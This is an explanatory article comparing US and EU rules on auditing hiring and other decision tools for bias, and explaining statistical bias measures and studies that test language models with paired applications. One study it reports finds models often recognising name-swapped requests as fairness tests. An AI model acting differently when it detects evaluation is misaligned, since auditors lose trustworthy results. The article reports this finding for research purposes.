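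The act required an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The deployer, meaning the business that used the system, could write the assessment or hire a contractor to write it. The assessment had to analyse whether the system posed known or foreseeable risks of discrimination and describe what the deployer had done about them. It also had to list "any metrics used to evaluate the performance" of the system, but the act didn't specify any metric, so a deployer could have complied without calculating selection rates.

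Separately, the deployer or a contractor had to review each system every year to make sure it was not causing discrimination. This comes close to an internal audit, and many companies would probably have run statistical tests to satisfy it, which may be why people kept calling the statute an "audit law". The assessments would not have been public. The attorney general could demand them, but they were exempt from the state's open records law.

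The act was stricter than New York's law in that it required deployers to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. The system's developer had a similar duty and also had to warn its other customers.

The requirements of Colorado's act never took effect. They were due to apply from 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed this to 30 June 2026, Government Technology reported. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in court on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice intervened on its side. A central claim was that the act violated developers' freedom of speech by making them build a preference for diversity into their products. On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Legislators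 introduced a replacement four days later, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the bill also delays the repeal of the 2024 act until that date, so the act formally remained law after 30 June 2026. This made little practical difference. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce the act over the summer.

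The new act drops the impact assessments, the yearly reviews and the general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. It mainly governs what companies must tell people. Before using a system that materially influences an important decision, the deployer must give notice, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe it in plain language, explain the system's role in it and say how to get more information. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system and may not simply default to its output.

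Developers must tell deployers their systems' purpose, the kinds of data used to train them and their known limitations. They no longer have to describe how they tested the product for discrimination before selling it, as the 2024 act required. Colorado's attorney general enforces the law, and violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem before enforcement.

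Developers and deployers still have one reason to test under the act, because they remain liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, each according to their share of the fault. The act also voids most contract clauses that would shift this liability from one to the other, so a vendor can no longer rely on a customer's promise to pay if the vendor's tool discriminates.

Colorado was still working out some of the details in the autumn of 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would clarify, among other things, what developers must disclose about the testing they have done, but its statement of purpose does not mention audits. A revised draft came out on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of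 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

### How California encourages testing

California's Civil Rights Department issued rules that took effect on 1 October 2025 and apply the state's existing ban on job discrimination to any "computational process that makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". That definition is much broader than New York's and would include a CV scorer whose output a recruiter treats as one factor among many. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* (2025) explains that the rules require no bias audit, but that if an applicant brings a discrimination claim, the presence or absence of testing can count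 as evidence of whether the employer met its obligations.

If an applicant claims that a CV scorer discriminates against women, an employer who has tested it every year and corrected the problems can show the court those tests, while one who has never tested it has to explain why. One lawyer quoted in the article calls this "kind of a backdoor way of mandating a bias audit". Employers must also keep records related to such tools for four years, which makes it harder to discard unfavorable test results.

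The incentive to audit is limited because an employer who finds a large gap between men and women and changes nothing has produced evidence that plaintiffs can use. Some employers may therefore prefer not to test. The rules also don't specify exactly what counts as an audit, and employers who don't ask applicants about their race lack the data to test for racial bias. Scott Jang, a lawyer who advises employers, doubted that there were enough credible outside auditors and recommended that companies examine how their vendors test. Courts may therefore often see the vendor's own tests instead of an outside audit.

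California's privacy agency has also issued rules on automated decisions, which apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules call for assessments of risks, including discrimination, but don't require a statistical audit of a tool's output either.

### Disclosure instead of audits

American states have moved away from requiring measures against bias and towards requiring disclosure about algorithmic tools. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) attributes this partly to lobbying by the technology industry and to White House efforts to override some state AI laws. There is also a serious case for disclosure.

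Notices cost companies less than yearly assessments, and they can reveal mistakes that an audit would miss. If a tool rejects a nurse because a database wrongly lists her licence as expired, an explanation lets her have the record corrected and ask to be reconsidered. An auditor comparing men's and women's selection rates would probably not notice her case. A disclosure law also avoids disputes over which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both Colorado acts, said the new one protects consumers without being onerous for businesses.

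One argument against disclosure rules is that a rejected applicant sees only their own result, so even accurate explanations would not show that a tool ranks women's CVs slightly lower than men's. Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, argues that AI is now so common that a notice of its use offers little protection, and that companies don't understand their tools well enough to know whether the tools discriminate. But he thinks enough disclosures could eventually lead to a "reckoning".

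The right to human review may also prove weak. Cody Barela, another lawyer quoted in the article, points out that an employer who receives thousands of applications can argue that reviewing every rejection isn't commercially reasonable.

The critics have the better argument on discrimination between groups, because finding it requires comparing the groups. But Colorado gave up a yearly internal search for discrimination and a duty to report any that was found, not an outside audit. New York's audit law is also largely a disclosure law, since it mainly requires employers to have certain numbers calculated and to publish them. Unlike Colorado's explanations, which each describe one person's case, those numbers describe groups.

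### Two routes under the European AI Act

The European Union regulates the CV scorer mainly as a product. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or uses it under its own name. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, policing and border control. AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a lift is also high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment under European product law. The same applies to AI that is itself such a product, as some medical software is.

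A provider can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, such as CV scorers.

For almost all the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone, under a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If the provider is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in a European database.

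Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III. They include facial recognition that identifies people at a distance, and systems that infer emotions or infer sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity, from people's bodies. The provider may still choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If neither the standards nor the specifications exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must do the assessment.

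Under this rule, every provider of such a biometric system needs an outside examination by a notified body until the standards are available. After that, a provider who follows the standards can do without one. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority does the examination instead of the notified body.

The notified body reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and it can get full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only by making a reasoned request, after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to verify conformity. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, during which the notified body periodically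 audits the provider's quality management.

For AI in regulated products, the AI Act adds its requirements to the assessment the product already needs. For example, if software detects tumours in X-rays, the notified body that examines it as a medical device would also check it against the AI Act.

### What the Act asks of data, accuracy and security

Both routes use the same criteria, and Article 10 sets out those for data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and complete as possible. It must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and take account of the place and setting of use. Data on applicants in Spain might therefore be a poor basis for a hiring tool sold in Finland.

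Article 10 also requires providers to document where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned it, and what they assumed it measures. Providers must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that European law prohibits. They must take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce any such biases they find. The Act allows them to use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions, which addresses one of the problems American employers face.

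Unlike New York's rules, Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not specify a measure of bias, so two providers could examine the same hiring data and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning after sale, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs feed back into its training. The provider must also protect the system against outsiders who try to change its behaviour. The article mentions poisoned training data, tampered model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks that extract confidential information.

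Unlike the drafters of the Chinese standard for generative AI, the European legislators attached no numbers to these requirements. They left standards bodies and providers to work out what "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate" mean for each kind of system.

Outsiders see little of the assessment. For most systems in Annex III, the database entry contains the declaration of conformity, a description of the system and the instructions for use. The instructions must include, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups. This information is the closest European counterpart to New York's published ratios, but the provider initially decides when including it is appropriate.

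Authorities can afterwards request the documentation and data, order the provider to correct the system, or take it off the market. A provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

### New dates, late standards and few notified bodies

These requirements were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the amending law of 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A hiring tool put on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date, so some older tools may never be assessed.

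Late standards were a main reason for the delay. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver them by April 2025. In October 2025, they released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment and set a target of the end of 2026 for the main texts. The delay matters to providers because a system that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Without a standard, a provider has to defend its own interpretation of words like "representative".

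The system of notified bodies was also behind schedule. Each member state must first set up an authority to examine and designate these bodies, and many missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. The Commission cited these delays, along with the missing standards, when it proposed the postponement in November 2025. The shortage of notified bodies would affect makers of biometric systems most, because only they must use one while the standards are missing.

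### The yearly audit of very large platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires outside audits of online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. To be designated, a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, the companies that run these services must pay an independent organisation to audit whether they meet the Act's obligations and any commitments they have made under codes of conduct.

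The auditors need expertise in risk management and algorithms. They must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and they must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. Their fee must not depend on the result, and the platform must change auditors after 10 consecutive years. The platform must also give them access to its data and premises and answer their questions.

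The audit covers much more than algorithms, including how a platform handles complaints and labels advertisements. The part most relevant to bias is Article 34, which requires platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to fundamental rights such as the right not to suffer discrimination. If a platform's algorithm shows engineering jobs mostly to men, the auditor would check whether the platform identified and analysed that risk properly, and whether its response was reasonable and effective. The auditor can test the algorithm as part of this check, but neither the Act nor its audit rules set a ratio that would count as too unequal.

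Detailed rules from 2023 require the platforms' auditors to reach conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance". The term comes from accounting, where it means high but not absolute confidence. An accountant who gives reasonable assurance states that a company complied. For limited assurance, a lower level which the rules do not accept, the accountant does less testing and states only that nothing suggested the company had failed to comply.

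For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform can fail because of its advertising archive even if its recommendation algorithm passed. If the auditor could not examine something, they must explain why in the report.

If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify why it won't and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, although it may remove confidential material. A negative opinion does not trigger a fine, but the Commission can use it as a reason to investigate. If the Commission itself finds a violation, it can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide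 annual turnover.

### The laws side by side

| Law | System covered | Examiner | Criteria | Publication | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Tools that dominate or replace judgment in hiring and promotion | Independent auditor, yearly | Impact ratios by sex and race or ethnicity, with no pass mark | Summary on the employer's website | None under the law itself, but possible evidence in a lawsuit |
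| Colorado, SB 24-205 (never enforced) | AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and other services | Deployer or its contractor, yearly | No unlawful discrimination, with no set measure | General statement on risk management, no results | Report to the attorney general within 90 days |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Automated tools in a similar range of decisions | Nobody | No testing required | Notices, and explanations to the people affected | Existing anti-discrimination law applies |
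| California, employment rules | Any tool that makes or facilitates job decisions | Employer or vendor, if they choose | Existing anti-discrimination law | No duty to publish tests | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
| EU AI Act, internal control | Most high-risk uses, including hiring | Provider | The Act's requirements, including Articles 10 and 15 | Database entry for most systems | Provider must fix the system before sale |
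| EU AI Act, notified body | Biometrics where the provider has not fully applied standards, and many regulated products | Notified body, or a public authority for police and migration uses | The same requirements | Database entry for most biometric systems | No certificate, so no sale |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | Independent auditor, yearly | The Act's obligations and the platform's commitments | Audit report and the platform's response | Platform must respond within a month, and the Commission may investigate |

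## How do auditors measure bias?

Among the laws described so far, only New York's specifies how to compare groups. Auditors elsewhere must choose among several measures, and different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 men and 40 women. Whether an auditor calls this bias depends on the measure, the number of applicants, and facts about them that the auditor often doesn't have.

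### The impact ratio and its margin of error

The men's selection rate is 50% and the women's is 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

A result that depends on one applicant needs a margin of error. Statisticians usually calculate it on the logarithm of the ratio and then convert it back. Each group contributes its rejection rate divided by the number of people advanced:

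standard error = √(0.6/40 + 0.5/50) = √0.025 ≈ 0.158

For a 95% confidence interval, the auditor multiplies this by 1.96 to get 0.31. The interval runs from 0.8 × e^(−0.31) ≈ 0.59 to 0.8 × e^(0.31) ≈ 1.09. If auditors repeated this process with many new samples of applicants, about 95% of their intervals would contain the tool's true long-run ratio.

The data are therefore consistent with a tool that advances women at 59% of the men's rate, which would be a clear fail, and with one that advances women at a slightly higher rate than men. A sample of 200 applicants is too small to show whether the tool passes, so an auditor could not justify reporting either "0.8, pass" or "0.78, fail".

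More applicants narrow the interval, but not always enough for a firm conclusion. With 10,000 of each sex and the same selection rates, the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.83. The auditor could then be confident that the tool advances women at a lower rate than men, but still couldn't say whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. Fewer applicants are needed when the ratio is well above 0.8. If the tool advanced 45% of women, for a ratio of 0.9, about 615 applicants of each sex would be enough to put the whole interval above 0.8.

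Courts tend to care more about statistical significance, which concerns how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the tool treated both sexes alike. For 50 men and 40 women, that would happen about 16% of the time, well above the conventional limit of 5%. In a large sample, a gap can be significant but still pass the ratio test. If a tool advances 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, the gap is highly significant, but the ratio is 0.96, which easily passes.

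The ratio can also be misleading when a tool accepts or rejects nearly everyone. A tool that advances 98% of men and 96% of women has a ratio of 0.98, although it rejects women twice as often. One that advances 2% of men and 1% of women has a ratio of 0.5, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. Some auditors therefore also report the difference between the rates, which is 10 percentage points in the original example.

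The four-fifths rule may soon lose its place in federal policy. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies when enforcing federal job discrimination law. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of that law. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. New York's audits don't depend on the outcome, because the city wrote the impact ratio into its own rules.

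### Tools that give scores

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide whom to interview, so the tool has no selection rate. New York's first draft rules would have required auditors to compare the groups' average scores instead. The ratio of those averages is a poor measure because it depends on the scale. If men average 50 points and women 40, the ratio is 0.8, but adding 100 points to everybody's score raises it to 0.93 without changing anyone's rank.

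The final rules replaced the averages with the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0.

But if the employer has time to interview only 20 people, and the 20 highest scores all belong to men, the men's selection rate is 20% and the women's is zero. The published ratio would still be 1.0, because it depends only on how many men and women score above the median, which separates the top 100 from the bottom 100, and not on their order within each half.

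Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at the auditing company Holistic AI analysed this weakness in *Local Law 144* (2023). They calculated the impact ratio at every possible cut-off, from advancing everyone to advancing no one. They proposed summarising the resulting curve by either the average ratio or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They suggested 0.8 as a provisional passing mark for both measures, but noted that other marks are possible.

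Both alternatives would reveal the problem with the 20 interviews. If the remaining 30 men and 50 women in the top half are evenly mixed, and the men and women in the bottom half are too, the women's average ratio is about 0.76, and their ratio reaches 0.8 at only about 65% of the cut-offs.

Filippi and colleagues also tested the measures on 77,460 real candidates of a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models and advanced people who scored at least 50 out of 100. They compared groups by sex and by ethnicity for each model, making 20 comparisons. In four of these, whether a group's ratio fell below 0.8 depended on whether they used the median or the company's real cut-off. In three of the four, using the median would have missed a disparity. For example, under one model, people of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cut-off. In the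 fourth, using the median would have flagged a disparity for Asian candidates, whose ratio was 0.799 at the median but 0.91 at the real cut-off.

Sixteen agreements out of 20 is better than the theoretical examples might suggest, and one of the three missed disparities was tiny (0.800 against 0.786). This company's cut-off was also fairly close to the middle of its candidates, and the median gives much less guidance for an employer who interviews only the top 2%.

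The alternatives also have weaknesses. Under the same model, the average ratio for people of two or more ethnicities was 0.83, so it did not show the disparity at the real cut-off either. The share of passing cut-offs, at 0.65, did show it. Filippi and colleagues recommend calculating several measures, and using the employer's actual cut-off if there is a fixed one.

The choice of cut-off can change which group appears worse off. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than white applicants, but white applicants were more likely to receive at least a 4. The groups were nearly equally likely to receive at least a 3. The estimates at the higher cut-offs were imprecise, so chance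 may explain some of the reversal.

### Who was actually qualified

Selection and scoring rates take no account of whether the tool was right about anybody. Suppose the auditor somehow knows which applicants could do the job well. In each group, the share who could is the base rate, here 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The tool's results might then look like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
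| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 40 |
| Advanced | 50 | 40 |
| Advanced and qualified | 40 | 32 |
| Advanced but unqualified | 10 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 32 of 40 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 8 of 60 = 13% |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 50 = 80% | 32 of 40 = 80% |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool advances. If it is equal across groups, a qualified woman has the same chance of advancing as a qualified man. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the tool advances, and some auditors want both rates to be equal across groups. From the employer's side, the relevant measure is positive predictive value, the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. If it is equal, a recommended man and a recommended woman are equally likely to be qualified.

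The tool treats the sexes equally by two of these measures but not by the false positive rate, because an unqualified man is more likely to get an interview than an unqualified woman. The impact ratio is still 0.8.

Calibration extends the idea of predictive value to scores. A score is calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the men and 80% of the women who get an 80 turn out to be qualified. This is useful, but a calibrated tool may not distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones at all. In this example, where 50% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, a program that ignored every CV and gave each man a 50 and each woman a 40 would be calibrated. With a cut-off of 45, it would advance all the men and none of the women.

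All these measures are hard to use in practice because nobody finds out whether the applicants the tool rejected could have done the job. Filippi and colleagues lack these "true labels", so they compare only outcomes. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) of the auditing company Eticas.ai give the same reason for New York's choice of the impact ratio, but they call the ratio alone "both limited and misleading" as a test of fairness. An auditor needs only each applicant's group and result to calculate it, although many applicants don't state their race.

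### Why the error measures conflict

The unequal false positive rates in the table are not a quirk of the example. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate, FPR its false positive rate and PPV its positive predictive value. In a group of n people, the tool advances TPR × p × n who are qualified and FPR × (1 − p) × n who aren't. By the definition of predictive value, the unqualified people it advances number (1 − PPV)/PPV for every qualified one. Therefore

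FPR × (1 − p) × n = TPR × p × n × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by (1 − p) × n gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are equal. Their false positive rates can then match only if their base rates match, or if the tool advances no unqualified people or no qualified people.

A larger difference in base rates makes the effect easier to see. If PPV and TPR stay at 0.8 for both sexes, but half of the men and only a fifth of the women are qualified, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for men and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for women. Among 100 women, the tool could match the men's rate by advancing 16 unqualified women instead of 4, along with the 16 qualified ones. Only half of the women it recommended would then be qualified, compared with 80% of the men, and an employer who noticed might start to give less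 weight to recommendations of women.

A group's selection rate equals p × TPR/PPV, where p is its base rate, so when both groups have the same TPR and the same PPV, the impact ratio equals the ratio of their base rates. In this version, the tool advances 50 men and 20 women, for an impact ratio of 0.4. That is half the 0.8 minimum under the four-fifths rule, even though qualified men and women are equally likely to advance.

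Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). In *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores* (2017), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores. If two groups' base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot have both the same average for qualified members of each group and the same average for unqualified members of each group.

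Both papers came out of the argument over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports that 52.3% of the Black defendants in the COMPAS dataset reoffended within two years, compared with 39.1% of the white defendants. Because these rates differ so much, ProPublica's complaint about false alarms and the developer's reply could both be correct.

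Fairness is still possible and worth measuring, partly because the size of the conflict depends on how good the tool is. If PPV rises from 0.8 to 0.95 in the example, the false positive rates fall to 4.2% and 1.1%, and the gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 3. The gap also depends on the base rates. At 50% and 40%, as in the table, it was under 7 points.

The base rates can also be wrong. Somebody has to decide who counts as qualified, often from managers' ratings of past employees. If managers underrated women, the 20% figure reflects their prejudice, and an auditor who accepts it will excuse a tool for repeating that prejudice. Records of reoffending have a similar problem because they normally show whom the police arrested rather than who committed a crime.

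Some researchers doubt that unequal false positive rates are good evidence of discrimination. In *The measure and mismeasure of fairness* (2023), Sam Corbett-Davies, Johann Gaebler and their co-authors argue that error rates depend on how risk or ability is distributed within a group. A tool that applies one accurate standard to everyone will produce different error rates if the distributions differ. I find it hard to see how an auditor could use that defence responsibly without good evidence that the standard is accurate for both groups.

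The result means that an audit can't reasonably require a tool to satisfy every measure at once, so the auditor has to say which errors matter most in the setting. In hiring, the most serious error is probably rejecting qualified people, so the auditor would look at the true positive rate. False alarms may matter most for a program used to keep defendants in jail.

### Changing one detail and nothing else

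The measures so far don't show why groups fare differently. When Gaebler and colleagues found unequal ratings among the Texas teachers, they couldn't tell whether GPT-3.5 was biased towards some groups or those groups had stronger applicants. So they ran a paired test, also called a counterfactual or correspondence test. They made copies of each application that differed in details such as the name and pronouns, and had eight language models rate them. The models generally rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones. Since the qualifications were identical, the difference had to come from the altered details.

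Pairing also makes better use of a small sample. Suppose the 100 men and 100 women in the example are 100 CVs, each submitted once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The tool advances both versions of 38 CVs, neither version of 48, only the man's version of 12 and only the woman's version of 2, so it again selects 50 men and 40 women. The 86 pairs with matching results show no difference in treatment, so the auditor only has to ask how often chance would split the other 14 at least as unevenly as 12 to 2. McNemar's test, the usual method, gives a probability of about 1.6%. That is decent evidence of unequal treatment, whereas the same selection rates proved nothing for 200 separate applicants.

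Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of invented candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, across 24,024 pairs.

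GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, output "yes" for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap in either direction. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after a correction for testing so many models.

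The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected and then moved the models towards neutrality. This explanation fits the results from OpenAI's models, but the researchers did not test it.

These gaps are too small to violate the four-fifths rule. If one group is called back 50% of the time and another 47%, the impact ratio is 0.94. A paired test can therefore find that a tool treats people differently because of their apparent race even when its impact ratio passes. A tool can also fail the four-fifths rule when changing the names would make no difference, as in the example of the truck drivers and their licences.

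Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found less bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applications, loans and emergency patients. They varied the names and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The order of the candidates affected the rankings at least as much as their names did, with those listed first gaining about 0.11 places.

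To check whether their method could detect bias, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The method measured a large planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They also used only 12 basic profiles in each field. Their results don't rule out small gaps like those Gao and colleagues measured, and they warn against treating the results as a certificate of fairness.

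Vohra and Ravikiran also found a problem with the simplest version of the test, in which the applications differ only in the name. The models ranked all of these applications equal and nearly always recognised the request as a test of fairness. They also ranked the candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But an auditor can't learn much from ties, and the researchers got usable rankings only by mixing the names among applications of varying quality.

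A paired test requires the auditor to run new inputs through the tool. An auditor can't do this with only the historical records that New York's audits normally rely on.

### A name is not a person's race or sex

In a paired test, the auditor changes a name, a pronoun or another word and draws a conclusion about race or sex. That conclusion can be challenged because a name can also suggest social class, education or citizenship, and a tool that marks down "Lakisha" may be reacting to any of these.

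*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of words. The researchers completed 2,484 anonymous CVs in twelve versions each, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five language models to estimate a salary. Besides different names and pronouns, male versions had adjectives like "decisive" and female ones had adjectives like "empathetic". All five models gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

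They then took 300 of the CVs and varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-sounding descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. Male names, titles and pronouns raised it detectably in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Much of the apparent response to sex was therefore a response to the adjectives in the descriptions. Whether this counts as sex bias is debatable, but if recruiters and referees describe women as empathetic more often than men, a tool that assigns lower salaries to people described that way will assign lower salaries to women.

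Different signals for the same group can produce opposite findings. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models. They indicated that a user was Black or white through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and measured how each signal shifted the answers compared with no signal. Shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, but shifts for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across types. Tests with some signals suggested that GPT-5.2 gave Black users positive answers to legal questions more often, while tests with others suggested it did so less often.

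These were requests for advice, and hiring tools may behave differently. The result still undermines any audit that swaps a list of names and concludes that a model is or isn't biased against Black people. It would be safer to conclude only that the model's output did or didn't change with those names in that task.

More fundamentally, developers can pass a name test by deleting the names. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teachers' job applications, race and sex were still fairly easy to predict from the remaining text, and the impact ratios hardly changed. If a tool penalises career breaks, and more women than men have taken them, swapping "Emily" for "Ryan" on the same CV will not reveal the disadvantage to women.

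Barach's method tries to address this by changing several suspect features at once. For each decision, it replaces the protected characteristics and their close proxies with the values of the advantaged group, runs the tool again and records any change in the score. This would let a rejected applicant see whether the decision depended on those features. In tests on census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest uncovered 55% of the harmful ones. Barach defines a harmful decision as one that the same substitution would reverse, which makes that figure less impressive. Someone also has to decide in advance which features are proxies and which are legitimate qualifications. Correcting the flagged decisions did not bring the groups to parity, because the features labelled as qualifications were correlated with sex and race.

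### Combined groups

Comparing men with women, and then Black applicants with white ones, can miss people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Suppose half of each sex in the example is Black and half is white, and the tool's results are as follows:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Black | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Both groups | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 90 of 200 |

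The impact ratio for women is still 0.8 and the ratio for Black applicants is 1.0, so the tool passes both comparisons. But it advances 30% of Black women and 60% of Black men, a ratio of 0.5.

Tests of language models suggest that such patterns do occur, though the group at a disadvantage varies. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Black women received the least favourable advice across 42 versions of the questions. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. An auditor who looked only at sex in the second case would have reported a preference for women and missed the disadvantage to Black men.

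New York's two sex categories and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 combined groups. Separating applicants over 40 from younger ones would make 28, and adding disability would make 56. Each added yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of groups. If 200 people applied, the 56 groups would average fewer than four members each.

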